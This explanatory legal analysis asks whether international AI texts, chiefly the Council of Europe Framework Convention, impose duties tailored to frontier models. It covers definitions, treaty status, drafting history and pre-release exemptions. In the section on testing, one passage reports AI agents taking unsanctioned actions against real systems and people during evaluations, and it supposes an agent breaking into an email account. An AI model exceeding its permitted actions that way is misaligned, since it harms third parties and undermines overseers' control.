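# Do international AI treaties and principles impose tailored obligations on frontier models?

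## What would count as an obligation tailored to frontier models?

Since 2019, governments have agreed on a series of international texts on artificial intelligence. The best known are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies; the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Most of these texts were written for AI in general, so the same provisions cover a spam filter, a program that ranks job applicants and the largest language model. Over the same period, the EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at developers of the most powerful models. Whether the international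 texts impose comparable obligations depends on what their rules cover, what they require, and whether they are legally binding.

### Models, systems and the OECD definition

A model is the trained core of an AI product. The OECD's *What is AI?* describes it as the component that turns inputs into outputs by inference, and explains that developers typically build an AI system by combining one or more models. A browser chatbot, for example, is a system, and the language model it runs on is one component. The same model may also be used in a coding tool, a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's complaints desk, each with its own interface, filters and operator.

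This matters in law because it settles who carries a duty. A rule about a model falls on the company that trained it. A rule about a system may fall on the firm that assembled the product or on the deployer, the hospital or bank that puts it to use. (EU law calls whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model and brings it to market its "provider".)

There is a case for regulating the model itself. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. In their example, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which a deployer doesn't control. The paper also reports the opposite view from the analyst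 Anton Leicht, who thinks that states with no frontier developer of their own will achieve more by governing deployment. A rule about systems is therefore not necessarily weaker than one about models, but it applies to deployers rather than model developers.

Most of the international texts, and some of the domestic ones, start from the same definition. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an AI system as "a machine-based system" that, for explicit or implicit objectives, works out from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. It adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. This wording dates from 8 November 2023, when the OECD's members removed the 2019 text's reference to "human-defined" objectives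 and added "content" to make clear that the text covers generative AI.

Other bodies quickly adopted the revised definition. The Council of Europe (2024) put it into Article 2 of the Framework Convention almost word for word, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". The Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), names the OECD text as the source and gives harmonising terms across countries as a reason for using it. The commentary helps with interpretation but is not authoritative. The EU AI Act's version, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, follows the OECD closely but moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the body of the definition. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its wording.

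A shared definition makes the texts easier to compare, but it does not distinguish frontier models from other AI systems. The OECD explains that the definition covers systems from simple to complex, deliberately leaves liability open, and may need extra criteria when a lawmaker applies it to a particular context. The Recommendation covers models indirectly, by treating building or adapting a model as one phase in the life of an AI system. The OECD calls everyone who plays an active part in that life an "AI actor", which includes both a company training a frontier model and a town council running a chatbot for parking permits.

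### General-purpose models, frontier models and compute

A lawmaker can limit a law to certain AI models by their breadth or their capability. The EU AI Act uses breadth to define a general-purpose AI model, which has "significant generality", can do many different tasks and can be built into many products by others. "Foundation model" means much the same. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and Schwab and colleagues treat them as a subset of general-purpose ones. For example, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere had both released general-purpose models, but on the estimates available in July 2026, neither had trained one large enough to meet California's statutory definition of a frontier model.

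The standard "at or near the highest capability of its time" shifts as models improve, and a statute needs a threshold that a company can check. Several laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the Act's stricter rules, while California sets its threshold at 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without loss, would reach the EU threshold in less than twelve days. A developer can estimate training compute before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

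### Legal forms

The OECD's catalogue of its own instruments shows how much the form of a text matters. An OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain, and an international agreement binds its parties. A Recommendation is not binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to follow. The OECD's AI Principles are a Recommendation, and so is UNESCO's text.

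A declaration, such as the one governments issued after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, states shared views or intentions and creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies, sometimes in words that governments drafted for them, such as the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Code. Domestic law is what ordinarily allows a regulator or court to penalise a company. EU regulations count as domestic law here because they apply directly to companies in every member state.

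Non-binding texts can later have legal consequences. For example, the OECD's definition of an AI system began in a non-binding Recommendation and now helps determine whom the EU can fine.

A treaty binds only those who have consented to it, and consent comes in stages. A state that signs a treaty signals support for it and, under the general law of treaties, must not act to defeat its purpose, but need not yet carry out its terms. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty starts to operate on the date it enters into force, under a condition set in the treaty itself.

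The Framework Convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the fifth qualifying ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would become binding on 1 May. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page, which the Dutch government maintains, showed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

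Even once in force, a treaty of this kind binds states and, in this case, the EU, but not companies. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, international law requires parties to bring their domestic law into line with their treaty obligations but lets them choose how. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors through the AI Act. A developer that ignored those principles would therefore breach at most the AI Act. The treaty itself would be breached if a party failed to give effect to it. Courts in some countries do apply treaty provisions directly, but clauses that begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" give a court little to enforce against a firm.

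### Three tests

An obligation counts as tailored to frontier models only if the text singles out powerful models as a class, requires conduct specific to them beyond what every developer or user of AI owes, and is legally binding.

An invented clause shows how easily these come apart:

> Before release, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations shall test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and shall report the result to the national authority.

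The clause passes all three tests if it is in a statute that is in force. It would fail the force test if the same words appeared in a code of conduct that the G7 published after a summit, even though the verb would still be "shall". It would fail the class test if the statute addressed it to "the provider of any AI system". The clause would still be binding, and the conduct would still make sense mainly for very capable models, but the makers of spam filters would owe it too. It would fail the conduct test if the statute kept the threshold but changed the duty to say that the developer "shall respect human rights and manage risks responsibly", because other developers would be expected to do that anyway.

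The clause could also go into a treaty, as "Each Party shall require developers to test". It would pass all three tests, but it would bind the state, and developers would owe nothing until the state legislated. If too few states had ratified the treaty for it to enter into force, it would bind no one. A yes on the force test must therefore be accompanied by who is bound and since when. Some treaty language is also weaker than its treaty form suggests. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's treaty, on safe innovation, provides only that each party "is called upon" to act, "as appropriate".

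Texts that mention powerful models without regulating them as such are harder to place. Schwab and colleagues faced this problem when they coded domestic instruments. They decided that a text does not define a class if it merely uses a term like "generative AI" or offers it as an example inside a broader definition. The same rule suits the class test. Under this rule, the OECD's 2023 revision made clear that generative AI was covered but did not single it out.

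The other awkward case is a duty that rises with risk. The Framework Convention requires parties to grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm, and Article 8 calls for transparency and oversight requirements "tailored" to "the specific contexts and risks". A government could rely on such wording to justify strict rules for frontier developers, which gives some support to the argument that a duty proportioned to risk is already tailored to the most dangerous models. But the wording does not oblige a government to write such rules. It might grade its rules entirely by use, with heavy duties for policing and light ones for retail, regardless of how capable the underlying model was. Any tailoring to frontier models would be the government's own decision, so the treaty clause would still fail the class test.

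Real instruments can meet some of these tests and fail others. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working draft, and it leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It also covers only domestic and EU instruments, so it cannot settle anything about treaties. It does suggest that an instrument's passing the class test is weak evidence that it passes the force test.

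### The instruments by date

- 22 May 2019: OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, revised on 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024
- June 2019: G20 AI Principles
- 23 November 2021: UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence
- 30 October 2023: G7 Hiroshima Process Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration
- 21 March 2024: United Nations General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
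- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit
- 13 June 2024: EU AI Act
- 5 September 2024: Council of Europe Framework Convention, opened for signature after its adoption on 17 May 2024
- 22 September 2024: United Nations Global Digital Compact
- 10 July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- 29 September 2025: California Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act
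- December 2025: New York Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act
- 8 July 2026: the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amending the AI Act

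## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require, and of whom?

The Framework Convention is the only treaty in the chronology above, and none of its articles refers to a specific type of model. A frontier developer's obligations would depend on each party's own law, and the convention gives parties wide discretion over what to require.

### Existing law may be enough

The Council of Europe treaty aims, under Article 1, to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and adjust them to the severity and probability of harm. Most of the later articles also open with the verbs "adopt or maintain".

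A government whose existing law already covers a point can keep that law and add nothing, because the convention lets it "maintain" measures. The Explanatory Report says old and new measures may be equally sufficient. It also accepts measures short of legislation, including official guidance, circulars, court decisions and industry agreements that support self-regulation. Article 1 allows laws that apply regardless of technology, so a general anti-discrimination statute could meet part of a government's obligations under the treaty without mentioning AI.

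The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to new problems. They say they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights. To illustrate the risks, they list uses of AI: distributing welfare, judging creditworthiness, hiring staff, policing, controlling borders, and selecting the posts and advertisements that people see. They also include "model building" and the fine-tuning of existing models among the activities in a system's life, so the treaty can in principle cover training a model, although an exemption for research narrows this considerably. The drafters' examples suggest grading measures by how AI is used rather than by a model's capability.

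### Strong and weak duties

The substantive duties start with two general ones in Articles 4 and 5. Articles 7 to 13 set out principles, and Articles 14 and 15 cover remedies and safeguards for individuals. Some articles are worded more strongly than others.

| Article | Subject | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Consistency of AI activities with human rights obligations | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
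| 5 | Democratic institutions, fair access to public debate | "measures that seek to ensure"; "measures that seek to protect" |
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "adopt or maintain measures to respect" |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight, including identification of AI-generated content | "measures to ensure" that "adequate" requirements are in place |
| 9 | Accountability for adverse impacts | "measures to ensure" |
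| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | "measures with a view to ensuring" |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | "measures to ensure" |
| 12 | Reliability of systems and trust in their outputs | "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" |
| 13 | Supervised environments for testing AI | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" |
| 14 | Remedies for human rights violations | "measures to ensure", where international obligations require remedies |
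| 15(1) | Procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects rights | "shall ensure" |
| 15(2) | Notice that a person is dealing with AI | "shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context" |

A party that must take "measures to ensure" something would struggle to defend measures that plainly did not work. "Seek to ensure" requires an effort, so a party can comply without achieving the result. "As appropriate" lets the party judge whether a situation calls for any action. Article 12 combines that phrase with the verb "promote", so it requires very little. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, Stoyanova (2025) points out that states need only promote reliability, not ensure it.

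Even Article 4 may be less demanding than it looks. According to the Explanatory Report, it imposes an obligation of result, meaning that parties can choose their methods so long as the outcome conforms to their human rights obligations. Stoyanova finds this confusing because, if the required result were the absence of harm, every state would always be in breach, and human rights law doesn't treat harm alone as a violation. A violation also depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to try. Stoyanova infers that the drafters were unsure or could not agree how demanding the duty should be.

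Suppose someone used a frontier model to flood an election campaign with invented news. Under Article 5, the state would need to show that it had measures in place aimed at protecting public debate, but it would not be in breach simply because the invented news appeared. The Explanatory Report suggests cybersecurity against foreign interference and action against disinformation as examples of such measures. Rules for the model's developer would be one possible measure among many.

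The duty in Article 15(2) to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system is weaker than in earlier drafts. The first published draft, from 2022, gave people a right to know. A July 2023 draft kept that right except where the use of AI was obvious, and added the option of dealing with a human where appropriate. The final text contains no such right, and a party need only "seek to ensure" notice "as appropriate for the context". The drafters qualified the duty because notice could, for example, defeat the purpose of some police operations, but they thought that a chatbot on a government website would probably still require it. Stoyanova observes that a person who doesn't know that an AI system was involved cannot easily challenge what it did.

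Article 14 contains the most concrete duties to individuals. Parties must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. They must ensure that systems that could "significantly affect" human rights are documented. They must also ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that people can complain to an authority. Each party decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean. Stoyanova criticises the significance threshold, which also appears in Article 15(1), because human rights law ordinarily entitles people to a remedy for minor interferences too.

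A benefits agency might use a frontier model to recommend which claims to refuse. Under Article 14, a rejected claimant should be able to learn enough to contest the refusal. The same would apply if the recommendation had come from a small classifier trained on a few thousand old cases. The duty depends on how the decision affects the person, which is sensible for a human rights treaty, but it places no extra obligation on the frontier model's developer.

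The Explanatory Report addresses the concerns behind frontier laws more directly than the treaty does. On Article 8, it suggests that transparency could include disclosing a system's known limitations, its training methods and details of its underlying models. Oversight could include audits, continuous monitoring of developing capabilities and, in some cases, protection for whistleblowers. On Article 15, the report says human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Such constraints could address a regulator's worry about losing control of an advanced model. But these are illustrations in a non-authoritative commentary, and they apply to AI systems of every kind.

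### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3(1) makes a party's obligations depend on who carries out the AI activity. Each party must apply the convention in full to its public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The drafters understand "public authority" broadly, to include ministries, regional governments, town councils and private persons who exercise official powers. In their view, a company acts on an authority's behalf when, for example, it works under a public contract or runs a public service.

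A developer that built an asylum case-management tool for a ministry could therefore fall within the full convention for that work. It is less clear whether the same would apply if the ministry only bought a standard chatbot subscription. Stoyanova notes that the meaning of "acting on behalf" is open to dispute. In either case, the state would be responsible for any breach.

Most of what frontier developers do is outside this category, because they train models with private money and sell access to businesses and the public. For such activities, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may amend its declaration at any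 time.

The treaty requires every party to address private-sector risks, so it does not exempt companies altogether, though people sometimes say it does. The Council of Europe's drafters say the obligation is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". On this reading, a government could meet the obligation by persuading its AI companies to sign a voluntary code, provided the code actually addressed the risks.

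A party that chooses to apply Chapters II to VI agrees to cover more matters, such as remedies, transparency and privacy. But most of those chapters also use the term "measures", with the flexibility already described. Stoyanova concludes that the difference between the two options is hard to specify. The declarations are useful mainly as evidence of what a government plans to do.

### Three declarations

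By October 2026 three signatories had put their choice on record, according to the Dutch government's list for the Council of Europe convention.

The EU's declaration of May 2026 is the most specific. It applies Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It relies on the AI Act to do this, though other EU law may contribute. Coverage depends on where a company does business, so an American developer that sells a chatbot in France is covered just as a French one is. The developer would have the same duties under the AI Act even without the convention.

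The declaration mentions only AI systems. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models will also apply to a frontier developer in the EU market, but EU legislators alone decided what those rules contain. The declaration adds an obligation to the other parties. Once the convention is in force, the EU must keep applying these principles to companies for as long as its declaration stands.

Ukraine chose differently when it signed in May 2025, declaring that it would take "other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities, consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. The declaration names no law or type of measure, so a model developer in Kyiv cannot tell from it whether to expect a statute, a regulator's guidance or an invitation to sign a code. Ukraine could write strict rules for frontier models and cite the convention as its reason, or it could decide that its existing consumer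 and data protection laws, together with some voluntary commitments, are enough.

Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but did not say through which law. Norway and Ukraine have signed but not ratified, so for now their declarations only state what they intend to do. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have also signed but have not made declarations, which they can leave until they ratify. The most important question about the treaty for developers in those four countries, whether Chapters II to VI will apply to them, is therefore still open.

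### How negotiators arrived at this text

The broad wording goes back to a choice the Council of Europe made before it had a draft. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and the committee published its study in December 2020. One option was an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations and rights that individuals could invoke. Another was a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them. According to Stoyanova's summary, the study listed several advantages of a framework convention. It would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature and rigid rules that could hold back innovation, and states would be more willing to commit themselves.

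Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty from 2022 to March 2024. All the Council of Europe's member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Stoyanova compared the four drafts the committee published before the final text and found that the level of protection fell as the negotiations went on.

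The first of these, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. It defined AI providers and users so that it could regulate them directly. It gave the people affected specific rights, including access to records and human review of decisions. It also sorted AI by risk, with a category for significant risk and a possible ban for unacceptable risks. The next draft, in early 2023, dropped the risk levels. The committee's Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 dropped the direct rules for private actors and most of the individual rights. It also dropped a requirement that public bodies have a legal basis for deploying AI and first consider whether its use was necessary and proportionate.

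Governments had not agreed to the stronger provisions in the revised Zero Draft, so "lowered" does not mean that they abandoned earlier commitments. The committee's chair and secretariat had prepared the draft, and the committee published it with a note that it did not reflect the outcome of negotiations. The comparison shows what governments would not accept, but the public record doesn't explain why. The committee's working papers are confidential, and its secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in 2025 that states' negotiating positions would remain confidential.

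Stoyanova also argues that a treaty without risk levels is not necessarily weaker than the EU AI Act, which has them. Under Article 6(3) of that Act, a system in a sensitive area such as asylum can avoid the "high-risk" label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention's general duties apply regardless of category, so a system cannot avoid them this way. This is a fair point about the uses of AI, but it is less relevant to frontier models, because a general duty covering every AI system adds no particular requirement for the most capable ones.

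*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, provides some of the missing explanation. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission representative and two members of the committee's bureau. They described whether to cover the private sector as one of the most contentious issues. EU officials wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right for parties to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working for them. Congress had not settled its approach to AI, and the Biden administration had little power to regulate private companies without Congress. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

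The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft still contained three versions of the scope article. One applied the convention to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, whether by governments or companies. Another applied it to public authorities and asked parties to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. A compromise version began with general coverage but let parties address private-sector risks "progressively". The final Article 3(1) is closest to the version centred on public authorities, but the European Commission secured a rule that each party must declare how it will deal with private entities not covered by the rules for public authorities.

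The EU had less to lose from this outcome than its negotiating position might suggest. According to Hoxtell, its officials knew that the AI Act would govern companies in Europe whatever the treaty said, and they gave priority to attracting signatories elsewhere. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but private-sector attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, which removed the direct rules for private actors. The timing suggests that companies no longer saw much at stake, although Hoxtell does not establish that this was their reason.

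Other provisions were weakened between the December 2023 draft and the final text. A bracketed article in the draft would have required parties to protect whistleblowers, but this protection now appears only in the Explanatory Report, as an option. The draft article on reliability mentioned requirements for safety, accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness, while the final Article 12 says only that measures "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security. A duty to preserve health, and possibly the environment, became a mention in the preamble. All of these provisions bear on frontier models, but they would have applied to other AI as well.

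There is no sign that negotiators ever tried to regulate foundation models as a class. The December 2023 draft's articles on scope, principles, remedies and risk management refer to AI systems throughout, and it defines an AI system in essentially the same way as the final text. The Zero Draft dates from five months before the release of ChatGPT, when few governments were thinking about foundation models. Stoyanova describes many provisions that were dropped during the negotiations, none of which concerned foundation or general-purpose models. That study focuses on human rights and could have omitted a minor clause, so this evidence is not conclusive for the earliest drafts.

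### Criticism and the drafters' answer

Civil society groups objected to the result while it could still be changed. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was among those that warned that the convention could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, argued that leaving companies outside the convention "would send a dangerous signal". These organisations could comment on drafts and speak in plenary meetings, but governments excluded them from the drafting group.

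The GPPi assessment is more mixed. Hoxtell thinks the convention's technology-neutral principles will help it last, much as the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has lasted through changes in computing. But Hoxtell expects the convention's treatment of private companies and its national security exemption to limit what it achieves. Parties are also likely to apply such broad principles unevenly.

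Technology neutrality has some merit here, because an amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If negotiators had written a training-compute threshold into the text in 2024, a single party could have blocked any update. But neutrality doesn't explain the compromise on companies. The broadest version of the scope article in the December 2023 draft named no technology either, and it would have covered private developers in full. Deciding whom to cover was separate from deciding whether to name specific technologies, and it had little to do with keeping the treaty current.

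Of parties that choose not to apply the convention's principles to private actors, the Explanatory Report says the drafters "expect the approaches of those Parties to develop over time", but it sets no date or minimum for that change. Parties must report periodically on what they have done about the private sector, which may create some pressure. They can strengthen or weaken their declarations at any time.

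### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The EU ratified at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and no one else had followed by late October. The signatories then were:

- fifteen member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
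- five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay
- the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members

The convention is not in force. Some websites say it took effect in 2025, which is impossible because nobody had ratified it by then. It cannot have taken effect since, either. Given the three-month wait, it would have needed its fifth ratification by the end of August 2026 to be in force by early December. The Dutch list can lag, and its change log for the convention shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature took a month to appear. But even with a delay that long, a list dated late October would not be missing four ratifications from August. In early December, the latest news from the Council of Europe's treaty office concerned other treaties.

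No EU country has signed in its own name, so unless more states sign, the three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe member states must come from the fifteen above. Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that the convention would probably get enough ratifications to enter into force, but that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. Albania, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland could bring the treaty into force by ratifying alongside the EU, but it would not then bind the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

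## Does the convention reach a frontier model before its release?

Once in force, the convention would apply only in part to an unreleased frontier model. Article 3(3) exempts most research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", a phrase the convention doesn't define.

Suppose a private company trains a very capable model, tests whether it can help people make weapons, uses it internally for eight months and then sells access to it. Suppose also that the convention is in force and that the company's home state has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The convention would bind the state, and the company would owe only what national law required. The question at each stage is therefore whether the convention would require the state to have a law or other measure that covers what the company is doing.

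### Training

Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe convention excludes "research and development activities" on unreleased AI systems. Without this exemption, the convention would cover training, because the drafters count model building as part of an AI system's life. The Explanatory Report mentions ethical and professional standards for scientific research, which may mean that the drafters were thinking mainly of scientists. But the article does not limit the exemption to universities or non-commercial work, and a company's training run is plainly "development", so the convention would not require the state to have any measure for it.

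Article 13, the weak call for supervised test environments, and Article 25(2) still apply despite the exemption. Under Article 25(2), parties must, "as appropriate", exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". If a government learned during the training run that the model had acquired a dangerous skill, it might have to tell other parties. But the article covers only what governments already know and does not require them to collect information from companies.

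The exemption does not hold if "testing or similar activities" take place in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training on millions of people's personal data could interfere with their privacy, but it is unclear whether training is "similar" to testing. If it isn't, data protection law would still apply, though not because of the convention.

Article 3(1) already limits the convention to activities that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law, so harmless research would be outside it anyway. Article 3(3) also excludes research that could lead to harm other than through testing, chiefly through the finished system's capabilities, which are the main concern with a frontier model.

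### Testing for help with weapons

The company's staff spend several weeks asking the model how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and biologists grade the answers. They find that the model gives useful help at the steps where novices usually fail.

An alarming test result would probably not bring the tests within the convention. The exception covers testing undertaken "in such a way" that it may interfere with rights, so whether it applies depends on how the company carries out the tests. Employees who question a model on a secure network do not interfere with anyone's rights, even if its answers are alarming.

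A looser reading is possible. In the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, testing is exempt if it does not "pose a potential for interference", with no reference to how it is conducted. If the company's tests produced a workable recipe and the company stored it carelessly, a lawyer could argue that the testing itself had endangered life. But that argument would concern the security of the tests rather than the model's capability.

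Trials on members of the public and tests in which the model acts on the internet would fall within the exception more easily, because they could directly affect people's rights. Schwab and colleagues report that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people in capability tests disclosed in July 2026, and that the UK AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. If an agent broke into a stranger's email account during a test, the state would need measures for that kind of testing, such as rules on where developers may run agents.

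The convention would not require the state to make the company report what its biologists found or act on the finding before release.

### Eight months of internal use

The company then gives the model to its own staff. The Article 3(3) exemption continues only if their work is research and development and the system is still not "made available for use".

In ordinary language, a system that hundreds of employees use every day is available for use, and Article 3(3) does not add "to the public" or "on the market". But the Explanatory Report lists "supply" and "making the systems available for use" as a single stage in a system's life, which suggests that the phrase means handing the system to someone else. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the exemption as covering systems "not yet made available for public use".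 The summary adds the word "public" itself and has no legal weight, but it shows that an informed reader can understand the phrase that way.

Even on Marcu's reading, the exemption would not cover everything the company did with the model. Further safety testing would clearly be research and development, but using the model to screen job applicants would not. Screening could affect the applicants' right to equal treatment, so the state would need measures that covered it whether or not the company had released the model.

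Using the model to write the training code for its successor is harder to classify. This is research and development on the successor, but may also count as ordinary use of the existing model. A developer could keep its best model in this role for years without selling it. If "available for use" means available to outsiders, the convention would not cover most of that work.

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which could recommend a non-binding interpretation.

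### Sale

The exemption ends when the company sells access. According to paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, systems that result from exempt research "would need in principle to comply" with the convention once they are available, "including in regard to their design and development". The state could therefore require the company to show how it chose its training data, what the weapons tests found and what it did in response. A company that expected to sell its model would have good reason to keep records from the start.

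This rule is useful, but it appears only in the commentary, and the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions. It would not apply to a model the company never released, and it would come too late for harm that occurred before release, for example if someone stole the model during the eight months of internal use.

The form of release could also matter, because the convention refers to AI systems throughout. A chatbot or a paid programming interface is clearly a system. A company that published only the trained model for others to build on could argue that it had supplied a component rather than a whole system, although the drafters' inclusion of model building would weaken that argument.

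### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention altogether. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

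Both exclusions could apply to parts of the example. If the weapons tests took place in a classified government laboratory, the state could treat them as a national security activity. According to the Explanatory Report, the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity that carries out the activity, so it could cover the company's staff as well as officials. A version of the model that the company adapted for the armed forces would fall under the defence exclusion.

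The national security exclusion exempts activities only to the extent that they relate to national security. Ordinary police work stays within the convention, as do "dual use" systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. A frontier model's commercial version would therefore remain covered even if an intelligence agency used the same model.

A government might treat any evidence that a model can help make weapons as a national security matter and keep the tests and their results outside the convention. The officials who apply the convention to the commercial version might then never see the most important findings about it.

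### What Article 16 would require

Article 16, on managing risks and impacts, is the part of the convention closest in subject to a frontier safety law. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures with certain features.

| Clause | Requirement | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 16(1) | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks by considering impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The state needs a process that covers the weapons risk, if that risk counts as an impact on human rights |
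| 16(2)(a) | Take account of context and intended use | The company sells access for almost any lawful purpose, so its intended use is of little help |
| 16(2)(b) | Take account of severity and probability | A severe but unlikely attack counts, although the company never intended it |
| 16(2)(c) | Consider the views of stakeholders, where appropriate | Almost anyone could be a victim, so the state might consult outside experts and civil society |
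| 16(2)(d) | Apply the measures repeatedly during the system's life | One assessment at launch is not enough |
| 16(2)(e) | Monitor for risks and adverse impacts | The state could have the company watch for misuse by customers |
| 16(2)(f) | Document risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | Someone must record the weapons risk and the response to it, but publication is optional |
| 16(2)(g) | Require testing before first use and after significant modification, where appropriate | The state decides which tests to require and which updates are significant |
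| 16(3) | Seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed | No set level of danger would oblige the company to withhold the model |
| 16(4) | Assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses | The state considers whether to ban particular uses of the model |

These requirements resemble those in a safety law, but they let the state decide who carries them out. The Explanatory Report allows parties to conduct the assessment "at regulatory level", by setting risk categories, or to assign it to those responsible for the system. Parties may also focus on predefined categories of system. A state could include frontier models among these categories, but it is not obliged to.

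The testing clause is difficult to fit with the research exemption, because tests before first use have to take place during research and development, most of which the convention does not yet cover. The simplest solution is for the state to make testing a condition of release, so that the company may develop the model freely but may not sell it untested. The deadline for the tests would again depend on the meaning of "use". If internal use counts, the company would have to test the model before giving it to its staff; otherwise, it could run the untested model internally for eight months first.

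Stoyanova points out that the convention requires a party only to assess whether a ban is necessary. Each party also decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters recommend bans or moratoria only for unacceptable risks, with a review procedure so that governments can lift them later. The clause on bans concerns "certain uses", so a state would have to consider whether to prohibit the use of AI to design pathogens, for example, but not whether to stop companies training models that could design them. Under the Zero Draft of 2022, supervision by national authorities could have led to bans on whole systems, but the committee dropped that procedure in its next draft.

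### Why "context and intended use" fits badly

Intended use is a sensible starting point for assessing a product with one purpose. If a hospital buys software to decide which patients a doctor should see first, an assessor can find out who the patients are, what happens when the software makes a mistake and whether a nurse can overrule it.

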